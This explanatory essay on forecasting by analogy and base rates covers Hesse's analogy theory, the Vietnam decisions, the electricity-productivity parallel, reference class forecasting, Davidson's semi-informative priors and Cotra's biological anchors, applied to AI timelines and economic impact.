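Two cases can be alike in many ways without giving much reason to believe a prediction, because the similarities may have little to do with the predicted outcome. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and get their light from it, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but apart from the sunlight they do little to explain why the Earth has life, so they are weak evidence for life on Mars.

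In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the facts in such an argument into three groups. The known likenesses are the *positive analogy*, and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* contains what we know about the source but have not yet established about the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces these terms to the economist John Maynard Keynes. A prediction always comes from the neutral analogy. Reid predicted life on Mars, and a forecaster today might predict that AI will take decades to pay off because an earlier technology did.

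### Why counting likenesses fails

Some similarities are irrelevant to the prediction. In an example the encyclopedia borrows, "has the same colour as" follows the same logic among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that line segments of the same length do too.

Even a close match between two systems of causes can mislead, so structure-mapping theory alone is not enough to judge an analogy. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, and some scientists have taken this as a sign that Mars could support life too. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it is more like Antarctica today. But the microbes live in Antarctica despite the cold, and ancient Mars was probably a better place for life, so the prediction is more likely to be true of the warmer Mars that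 resembled Antarctica less.

Hesse required a causal connection, in the source, between the known likenesses and the predicted feature. She also thought an analogy fails once someone shows that an essential part of that connection is missing from the target. For example, physicists long treated heat as a kind of fluid, and on her view they lost their justification when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Her causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning as well. He was right, although he knew of no cause that connected the twelve likenesses to the one he predicted. But Franklin called for an experiment to test his prediction, and a forecaster writing about 2040 cannot test one that way.

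In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha revised Hesse's account and reduced the requirements to two. First, the similarities must be clearly connected to the predicted feature in the source. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. Which differences are critical depends on the connection, so the forecaster has to state the connection before anyone can judge them.

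The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May gave government officials similar advice in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They told officials to write down the likenesses and differences between then and now before debating what to do. Their advice combines with Hesse's and Bartha's conditions into a procedure of five steps:

1. State the source, the target and the feature that the forecaster predicts.
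2. Name the mechanism that produced this feature in the source, and check that it really did.
3. Check whether the target has the same mechanism.
4. List the differences, and mark those that could block the mechanism or speed it up.
5. Look for a rival source that fits the target about as well and predicts the opposite.

Weber and Wang (2025) developed similar steps for policymakers who want to copy a programme that succeeded somewhere else. The case for all such procedures rests on argument and past failures, not on experiments showing that they improve people's forecasts. The steps also don't produce a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for drawing conclusions by analogy. At best, a reader who follows the steps learns whether to take the prediction seriously and which facts to look up next.

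### The Vietnam decisions

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson sent American ground troops to Vietnam in large numbers. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that three analogies explain the choice. Two supported fighting: Munich, where Britain agreed in 1938 to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and Korea, where American troops had fought from 1950 to save the South from the Communist North. The third, the 1954 defeat at Dien Bien Phu that ended France's own war in Vietnam, supported staying out. Khong argues that the officials used these cases to work out what was at stake and what would succeed, not merely to justify a decision.

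The Korean analogy predicted that American troops could save South Vietnam, as they had saved South Korea by driving back an army that had crossed a border. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) defends American officials' view that the major Communist powers directed the Korean War, but accepts that the conflict in Vietnam had local roots. The officials could have known about those roots, because two years before the troops went in, William Jorden of the State Department reported in a memo that the Viet Cong, the Communist fighters in the South, got most of their manpower from the South Vietnamese population. The teaching archive DocsTeach pairs his memo with "Aggression from the North", the official paper he wrote in 1965, which denied that the war was a local rebellion.

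George Ball, the under secretary of state, did make the kind of list that Neustadt and May later recommended. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum that included a set of differences between the Korean and Vietnam wars. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to support and a population ready to fight, and the war had begun with an open invasion. Later that month William Bundy, another State Department official, circulated a 42-page paper of options. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on these documents, Bundy's paper did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments. In a later memorandum to Johnson, Ball also drew a parallel between the wars, pointing out that the United States had misjudged how far it could go in Korea before China entered the war, and might do so again.

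The Munich analogy fails at an earlier step, because its mechanism is uncertain even in the source case. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) points out that the usual lesson assumes firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler and prevented the Second World War, and nobody can check that. Johnson still wrote in a note to himself, "To give in = another Munich", and Senator Mike Mansfield's repeated warnings that Vietnam was a different case did not persuade him.

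Johnson's advisers did examine the Dien Bien Phu analogy. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, wrote a memorandum on whether the French defeat was a useful comparison. He found important differences, including that France had fought a colonial war with a divided public at home. So the advisers knew how to test an analogy, and they thoroughly tested the one whose conclusion they disliked.

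Better testing might not have kept the United States out of the war. Johnson's government also feared that allies would stop trusting American promises, and it might have fought for that reason alone. Khong reports that international relations specialists have found that historical analogies generally mislead policymakers. That may be true, but scholars have more reason to study analogies that preceded disasters than ones that worked and were forgotten.

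### Electricity and the forecast that AI will take decades

We can apply the full procedure to the claim that AI's economic effects will take decades because electricity's did. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, give other reasons for expecting slow change, but many people make the claim without them. The source is the American factory between about 1880 and 1930. The target is the software agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as finding and fixing a fault in a company's code. The predicted feature is a gap of decades between a working technology and a large rise in productivity.

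The economist Paul David made this comparison famous in *Computer and Dynamo*, where he used it to explain why the spread of computers had raised measured productivity so little. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives a more detailed history. Output in American manufacturing, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of separate inventions.

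Factories had electric motors long before this. In the older system, a steam engine or water wheel turned heavy shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. At first, many owners used a motor to turn a section of shafting that drove a group of machines, and changed little else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces that change across these fifty years. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with the machines arranged in the order the work passed through them. One department could also stop for alterations while the others kept running.

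David and Wright give several reasons why this took so long. Most owners already had a plant that worked, and it did not pay to replace it early. Electric power became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities took over from small generators inside factories. Firms also had to rethink how they divided and arranged the work. Finally, the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than ten years before. Employers began to hire more selectively and keep workers longer, while easy investment conditions let them build new plants.

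So the word "because" in the forecast covers at least four causes, and they do not hold equally well for software agents.

| Cause of the delay in factories | Does it hold for software agents? |
|---|---|
| Cheap power needed new regional networks | Mostly not for users, who already have computers and the internet, though chips and data centres limit the total supply |
| Old plants still worked | In part: firms keep old software and records, but need no new buildings |
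| The gains required a new arrangement of the work | Probably, unless an agent can take over an existing job whole |
| Labour and investment conditions changed only after the war | Unknown, because it depends on wages, interest rates and competition |

The argument depends mostly on the time firms need to rearrange work. A firm that gives every employee an AI assistant but keeps the same meetings, approvals and handovers is like a factory owner who attached a motor to the old shafts. Narayanan found that the reliability of leading models has improved far less than their accuracy. This matters because a firm whose agents fail unpredictably has to design new procedures for checking their work. If agents become as dependable as good employees, they can fit into existing procedures, and the need to rearrange work will cause much less delay.

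In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that reported using AI rose from under 4% in the autumn of 2023 to nearly 10% in the summer of 2025. This fast rise suggests that few firms have to wait for a new network before they can start using AI, but it doesn't show whether they have reorganised their work. In 1919 American factories already got just over half of their power from electricity, and most of the rise in productivity was still to come. A forecaster who expects a long delay can therefore accept almost any adoption figure. To test the forecast, one could compare firms that redesigned their work around agents with similar firms that only bought subscriptions.

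Some differences between AI and motors suggest that firms will adopt AI faster, and others suggest the opposite. Unlike a motor, which could not plan a better factory, an AI agent can rewrite old software or draft a new procedure, so AI may make the changes it requires easier. But an AI's error can be harder to notice than a stopped motor. A wrong clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years, which gives firms a reason for caution that factory owners did not have.

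Removing one cause of delay may also shorten the wait by less than it seems. If several changes are all necessary and can go on side by side, the total delay is that of the slowest:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, …)

where T is the time until the large gains arrive and T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the times that the separate changes take. Suppose that new power networks need 30 years and new ways of working need 25. A technology that does without the networks still takes 25 years. In the American case, cheap power, new plants and a new labour market all arrived within roughly a decade of one another, so the history does not reveal which of them had been holding the others up.

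Other countries took less time. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country that adopts a technology later can use the developed version without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Firms might copy one another's use of AI in the same way, once some of them have found methods that work. But fast diffusion did not guarantee a large effect on productivity. Productivity in British manufacturing rose by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War but far below the American figure for the 1920s.

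The same paper contains a rival source for the analogy. In the mid-1980s, personal computers replaced dedicated word processors, machines that only produced documents, within a few years. Personal computers were more flexible and worked with many of the same printers. Software agents also run on equipment that offices already have, so this source implies fast adoption. But David and Wright add that personal computers did very little to change how organisations arranged their work or how much groups of people produced together. This source therefore leads to a different forecast from the electrical one about adoption, but the same forecast about productivity.

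After all five steps, the analogy no longer supports predicting a delay of decades, because the length of the original delay depended on conditions particular to American factories and on events such as the First World War. The analogy still supports a weaker claim, that firms can use a technology widely for years before it raises productivity much, if the gains depend on reorganising work. David and Wright were about as cautious with their own comparison. They thought the history justified saying in 1999 that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. But they denied it showed that a surge must come or that computers would follow the dynamo's path, because the path of computers would depend on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made. To predict a delay of decades for AI, a forecaster needs evidence of how long today's firms take to reorganise around it.

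### Whether forecasters should give up analogies

Most of these steps end in a question about AI itself, so the analogy may seem unnecessary. In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, argued that people who discuss the risks of AI should largely stop relying on analogies and argue from evidence and detailed models. He had collected examples in which writers compared AI to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and the broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett accepted that such comparisons can help explain an unfamiliar idea. But he objected that they make people think they have a model of how AI will behave, when the likenesses are too shallow for us to learn anything important from them.

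Barnett also accused people of choosing analogies for the impression they make. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, had relayed a comparison between training an AI system and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised creature *could* turn dangerous, but he saw no reason to think it a better guide than the dog to how likely that is. He noted that people who worry about AI quickly find flaws in reassuring comparisons, such as one with Google Maps, and asked them to apply the same rigour to their own. Johnson's advisers were likewise quicker to find flaws in the Dien Bien Phu analogy than in the analogies they favoured.

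Critics replied that nobody can reason about something that doesn't exist yet without starting from things that do. They found an example in Barnett's own essay, where he described the AI systems he expected as born into human society, shaped by people and offering friendship to hundreds of millions of them. He said this was a picture, not an argument. One critic observed that it still brings children to mind, which makes the friendship sound reassuring. The same sentence would be alarming after a paragraph about alien minds with unknown goals. If Barnett had written that AI will be like our children, any reader could have asked whether it will. Other critics added that he was extrapolating from today's language models, which also means choosing a source for an analogy, and perhaps a riskier one because it looks like plain observation.

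The critics are right that a writer can make a comparison without the word "like", and that an analogy is easier to examine when it is stated openly. But Barnett is right that stating it openly isn't enough. Officials discussing Vietnam cited Korea and Munich by name and still did not test the analogies properly. Barnett accepted analogies as evidence when the forecaster gathers all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and counts how often each outcome occurred.

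A critic objected that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, which makes the retriever a less typical case than the chimpanzee. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, as breeders do with dogs, whereas nobody has bred chimpanzees to live with people. This answer relies on a mechanism, selection for behaviour, so a reader can test it. Breeders chose dogs by how they behaved, and the friendliness mostly carried over to situations the breeders had not arranged. Developers also select by the behaviour they can observe. Facts about dogs or chimpanzees will not settle whether good behaviour in training carries over to unfamiliar situations, especially in a system more capable than the people who check it, but researchers can study this directly in AI systems.

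## Using many past cases: reference classes and base rates

In the 1970s, psychologists proposed a method for the kind of counting that Barnett accepted. In *reference class forecasting*, the forecaster starts from the base rate, so that no single striking case, such as Munich or the electric motor, can determine the forecast. But for AI, the choice of reference class can change the forecast more than tenfold.

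### From a school curriculum to a tram line

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that planners underestimate costs, risks and completion times. Kahneman had seen this in a team he joined to write a school curriculum on decision-making. The members expected to finish in about two years. Then one of them, who knew of other such teams, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not thought to use this knowledge when he made his own guess of about two years. The team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, attributed such errors to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique, which leads people to forecast from their plans and neglect statistics from past cases.

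The remedy is to choose a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and then decide where in the distribution the new project belongs. In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the consultancy COWI turned these steps into official guidance for the UK Department for Transport.

Reviewers applied the guidance that October to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The business case put the cost at £320 million, including £64 million for surprises. From the overruns on earlier projects, the reviewers calculated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. Edinburgh's trams began running in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. Using the base rate had moved the estimate in the right direction, but much too little. The reviewers had warned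 of this. The guidance assumed that a project had reached the decision to build, and the tram line was still at an earlier and riskier stage, so it did not quite belong to the reference class even though it was a transport project.

### Tests of forecasting from several cases

A forecaster with only a handful of similar cases can still use them systematically. To test this, Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Experts who used only their judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. In the structured version, experts listed analogies, rated how similar each one was to the conflict, and matched the analogy's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not adjust it to suit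 their first impression. These forecasts were right 46% of the time.

Accuracy reached 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts may have done better because they knew more to begin with or happened to get a familiar kind of conflict, so the result doesn't show that experience made the method work better.

Expertise did not help much without structured analogies. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found neither group much better than guessing. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, high-confidence forecasts were right less often (28% of 68) than low-confidence ones (41% of 35). When Green had people role-play the parties to conflicts, 62% of the resulting forecasts were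 right, so structured analogies may not be the best method for this kind of question.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, looked at business decisions. In a study of private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies led to better forecasts than a few analogies the investor already knew well. They also tried a new method on film revenues, *similarity-based forecasting*, in which more similar cases count for more. A simple way to do this is

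forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₖyₖ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

where each y is the outcome of a past case and each s is its similarity to the new one. Suppose three earlier films took £20 million, £50 million and £200 million, and a studio rates their similarity to its new film at 3, 2 and 1. The forecast is £60 million. A plain average would give £90 million, and an executive who remembered only the hit might expect £200 million. McKinsey Quarterly reports that film executives often do work this way, building a detailed case for one film and looking at other data only after they have formed an impression.

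None of these tasks is much like forecasting AI. The conflicts had a short list of possible outcomes, and a studio can look up what hundreds of earlier films earned. There are no earlier arrivals of AGI to look up. Forecasters are usually asked when it will arrive, and they may wait decades to learn whether they were right. These tests give some reason to write down several cases before forecasting and to let someone else combine them, but they can't show how accurate the result would be for AI.

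### Choosing a class for something that has never happened

Any case belongs to many classes, and the base rate usually differs between them. This is the *reference class problem*. The logician John Venn gave the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Our estimate of his chance of reaching sixty-one depends on whether we class him with Englishmen of fifty or with people who have tuberculosis. *The outside view isn't magic* compares choosing a class to choosing variables for a regression, the standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from others. With data on enough projects, a statistician can find out which features matter, but there are no such data for AGI.

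Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to make an estimate despite this difficulty. His definition of AGI also required that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and who has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI has not yet arrived. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

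Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, describes it as a sequence of trials, each of which could succeed or fail. In the simplest version each calendar year is one trial. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability p, the chance of success in the very first year of research. In Davidson's preferred version, the forecaster then reasons as if they had already seen 1/p trials, exactly one of which succeeded. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

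1 / (1/p + n)

To find the chance of success within m more trials, multiply together the chances that each one fails and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 years of failure, and the forecast covers the ten years to the end of 2036. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in effect used p = 1/2 when he asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. That value gives a 10/81 chance of success in those ten years, or about 12%. With p = 1/300 and the same 70 years of failure, the chance is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

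Laplace's value makes little sense here. In 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years, which is too high because ambitious research projects don't usually succeed at once. It also makes the ten-year figure depend on the length chosen for a trial, since two-year trials give 83% and one-month trials give 99%. Davidson therefore looked for a more sensible first-trial probability in four reference classes. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for the ten years to 2036 using his values.

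| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50, with a cautious estimate of 1/300 | 0.3% to 8%, with a cautious estimate of 2.6% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
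| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4% |

Davidson thought the mathematical conjectures had the best data but were the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant, but his data for them came from a list of 11 past achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years, and so left out projects that failed. For the third class, he assumed that only two such transformations had ever occurred. He called all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

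The starting year matters less, at least when p is small. With p = 1/300, Davidson's own forecast was 4.2%, based on 64 years of failure and the 16 years left until 2036. Starting the count in 2000 raised it only to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, cut it to 0.22%. But that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the computer age. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the forecast rose to 3.1%.

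In this model, there is little support for the argument, which people sometimes make, that AGI must be far off because researchers have been failing to build it since the 1950s. If p is 1/300, 70 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1/370, because someone who already expected AGI to take a long time learns little from those failures. A very low forecast has to come mostly from the belief, before any research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

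### Counting research or computing power instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1957, so it seems odd to treat the two years as equal attempts. Davidson's second version of the model counts each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI as a trial. He assumed that the total in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research between 1930 and 2014, and that in AI it grows by about 11%, which is how fast the number of published papers had risen. At that rate, AI gets through about two and a half normal years of research in each calendar year. The 70 years of failure then count as about 174, and the next ten as about 25:

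25 / (299 + 174 + 25) ≈ 5%

The forecast nearly doubles, from 2.6% to 5%. Faster growth means more past failures and more future chances, but the 299 that represents the forecaster's initial doubt stays the same, so it affects the forecast less.

Trials can also stand for computing power, with one trial for each 1% increase in the computation that developers use to train the largest AI system. This version needs two more assumptions. The first is how many doublings of computing power count as one doubling of research. Davidson used about five, based on a study of how much less computation image recognition required as algorithms improved. The second is how much the most expensive training run will cost by 2036, so a method that began by ignoring the details of AI now depends on a forecast of AI companies' spending. With p = 1/300, he got 7% for a cost of $100 million and 13% for $100 billion.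 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so developers reached the lower figure about thirteen years early.

Davidson's central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power. The computing power estimate also drew on comparisons with the computation in brains and in evolution. He combined the three, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

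A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Grokking* guide objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone of its probability. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but argues that the choice of p matters more than this simplification. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early decades, but after about fifty years their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

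The more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI, so the model counts a failure to build AGI in 2026 the same as one in 1957. In 2021 he thought this made the forecasts for the next few years too high, because AI systems then fell so far short of AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the same omission may now make near-term forecasts too low. The model is a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at AI itself, and a forecaster who stops there ignores most of the evidence.

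### How often technologies make sudden jumps

Some questions about AI have past cases to count. One is whether progress will be roughly steady or will jump suddenly, which would leave people less time to prepare. The research group AI Impacts examined 38 trends in technologies from ships to superconductors for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020). It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress came. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

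In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that 12 of 38 trends (32%) included at least one jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend and put progress a century or more ahead of it. Grace traces these jumps to ten events. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of the trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

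The 32% figure covers whole histories, some of them centuries long, so it is not the chance that AI will have such a jump in the next decade. The average trend had about 0.001 such jumps per year, which suggests a chance of around 1% in ten years. But 1.4% of all new data points were such jumps, which works out at about 13% in ten years for an AI measure that gains one new data point a year. The same study therefore gives 1%, 13% or 32%, depending on whether one counts years, data points or trends.

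All three may be too high, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a quicker survey of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to involve a big jump. Its author guessed that about a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard on closer study, which would be 4 of the 50, or 8%.

Jumps were also much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, 11 had a jump of at least a century. None of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had a jump that large. Nuclear weapons, though powerful, did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. In AI, the ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. Neither did the error rate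 in image recognition when AlexNet won the leading competition in 2012, although many people remember that as a sudden breakthrough. But the earlier trend in image recognition covered only two years, which is very little to extrapolate from. A forecaster who expects a jump in AI should say which measure will jump, since a jump in a test score need not bring an equal jump in usefulness.

### The dispute over the outside view

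The outside view reached debates about AI partly through Hanson. His mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) quoted two psychologists on how the two kinds of forecast differ. In 2008 he used the outside view to defend his expectation of much faster growth. He counted perhaps four times when something new began to grow far faster than anything before it: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He warned that people keep reasoning from details even after they learn that the outside view works better, because details let them show off what they know. So he expected them to find excuses for treating the next change as an exception, as investors had done with the dotcom economy.

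Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people use the phrase "outside view" to end an argument without settling which reference class applies. A commenter had put the idea of an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, none of which, the commenter said, had come true. Hanson put it in a class with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of design by humans, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Each class leads to a different forecast, and we'll know which was right only afterwards. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

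He also argued that the experiments supporting the outside view involve a much easier kind of problem. In one, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually had in the past. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, because the past cases are numerous and the new one differs from them no more than they differ from one another. Self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one student essay differs from the next. In his parable *The Outside View's Domain*, which takes the mistake to an extreme, Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and he dismisses every objection that the two cases differ as a failure to take the outside view.

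Hanson answered that he had never tried to stop the discussion and had offered many arguments besides this one. He thought that the two views differ only by degree and that what matters is how well tested a forecast's concepts are. He fairly asked for the track record of people who reason from concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes, and he admitted that this gives only weak and vague predictions when the subject is new. But he was right that the experiments, which show that students should look at when they finished last time, give little support to a forecast that relies on four events spread over hundreds of millions of years.

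By 2021 the term had become vaguer still. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines was on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He worried that all these methods get credit for the success of reference classes in experiments, and proposed that people drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the exact method they are using.

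Some readers found this too strict, because they still wanted a word for reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms. Yudkowsky feared that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting". To prevent that, he used his barrel to suggest a rule that a forecaster is using an analogy if the new case is less like the members of the class than they are like one another.

By this rule, the Edinburgh review comes close to a real reference class. Hanson's growth phases are an analogy, or the extension of a very short trend. Davidson's forecast for AGI is a prior, or starting probability, that he chose partly by intuition with the help of four analogies. It may still be reasonable, but the experiments on planning and film revenues provide little evidence about how far to trust it.

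## Finding the assumptions that set the date in a numerical forecast

Forecasters who extend a trend don't need a reference class, but they do have to choose a curve, and that choice can also rest on an analogy. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, predicted internet use with a curve that ecologists use for animal populations. A species that reaches a new habitat multiplies quickly, slows down as food and space run short, and levels off at the number the habitat can support. The result is an S-shaped *logistic curve*:

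y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y(t) is the share of people online at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is when the share reaches half the ceiling. Modis reported that 68% of Americans were online, saw growth slowing everywhere, and concluded that the boom years were over. But by 2023 the American share had reached 93%, according to *America's Internet Plateau* (2026).

The S-shaped curve was a reasonable choice, since no more than 100% of people can be online. But a ceiling estimated from early figures is right only if the number of people the internet can reach stays the same. Smartphones and cheaper connections later brought in people the internet had not reached in 2005, and the equation has no term for that change.

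An exponential curve, which grows by the same factor every year, would have done worse. In FRED's *Internet users for the United States*, the share of Americans online rises from 4.9% in 1994 to 16.4% in 1996. At that rate, it would have reached 187% by 2000. But the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart in the early years, because the 1 in the logistic equation hardly matters long before t₀, and without it the equation is exponential. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint then fits the data just as well as a lower ceiling with an earlier one.

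People who argue about whether AI is levelling off face the same difficulty, and the way researchers measure AI adds to it. A benchmark is a standard test, and its scores must flatten as they approach 100%, whether or not the systems keep improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

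score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how widely the difficulty of its questions varies, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model as capable as the test is difficult scores 50%. On this scale, the best models improved in a roughly straight line while the individual tests flattened one after another. So a flat line on one test is poor evidence that AI has reached a ceiling.

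Fitting a straight line is also a choice. Epoch AI, which maintains an index based on this method, later found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The forecast date depends on whether the forecaster fits one line through all the data, fits a second line to the data since April 2024, or treats the acceleration as the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper.

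### Varying the numbers

A *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would change the conclusion substantially. To find it in a numerical forecast, list every number and every choice of curve, give each a plausible range, and change them one at a time to see how far the date moves. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Many forecasts of AI timelines reduce to one equation:

T = log(R / A) / log(g)

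T is the wait in years, R is the level of some quantity that the predicted ability requires, A is the level today, and g is the factor by which it grows each year. An error in R or A adds or subtracts a fixed number of years. If the quantity doubles every year, a tenfold error in either moves the date by 3.3 years. An error in g multiplies the whole wait, so it matters most when the forecaster thinks A is far below R.

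### The biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, whose chimpanzee comparison Barnett criticised, wrote a long report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report forecast when AI might become *transformative*, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra measured the training an AI system needs by the number of arithmetic operations involved. Training GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about 10²³ operations.

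Cotra asked how many operations it would take to build transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford them. Nobody knew how many operations it would take, so she estimated the number by analogy with biology. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report lists six such estimates, or *anchors*.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will require | Operations (median) | Weight |
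|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to several days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
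| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The *horizon* is roughly how much experience is needed to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. A system that learns from projects lasting months needs far more data than one that learns from single sentences. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

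The second part of the model is a set of trends. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the number of operations required. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, and she rounded the median to 2050.

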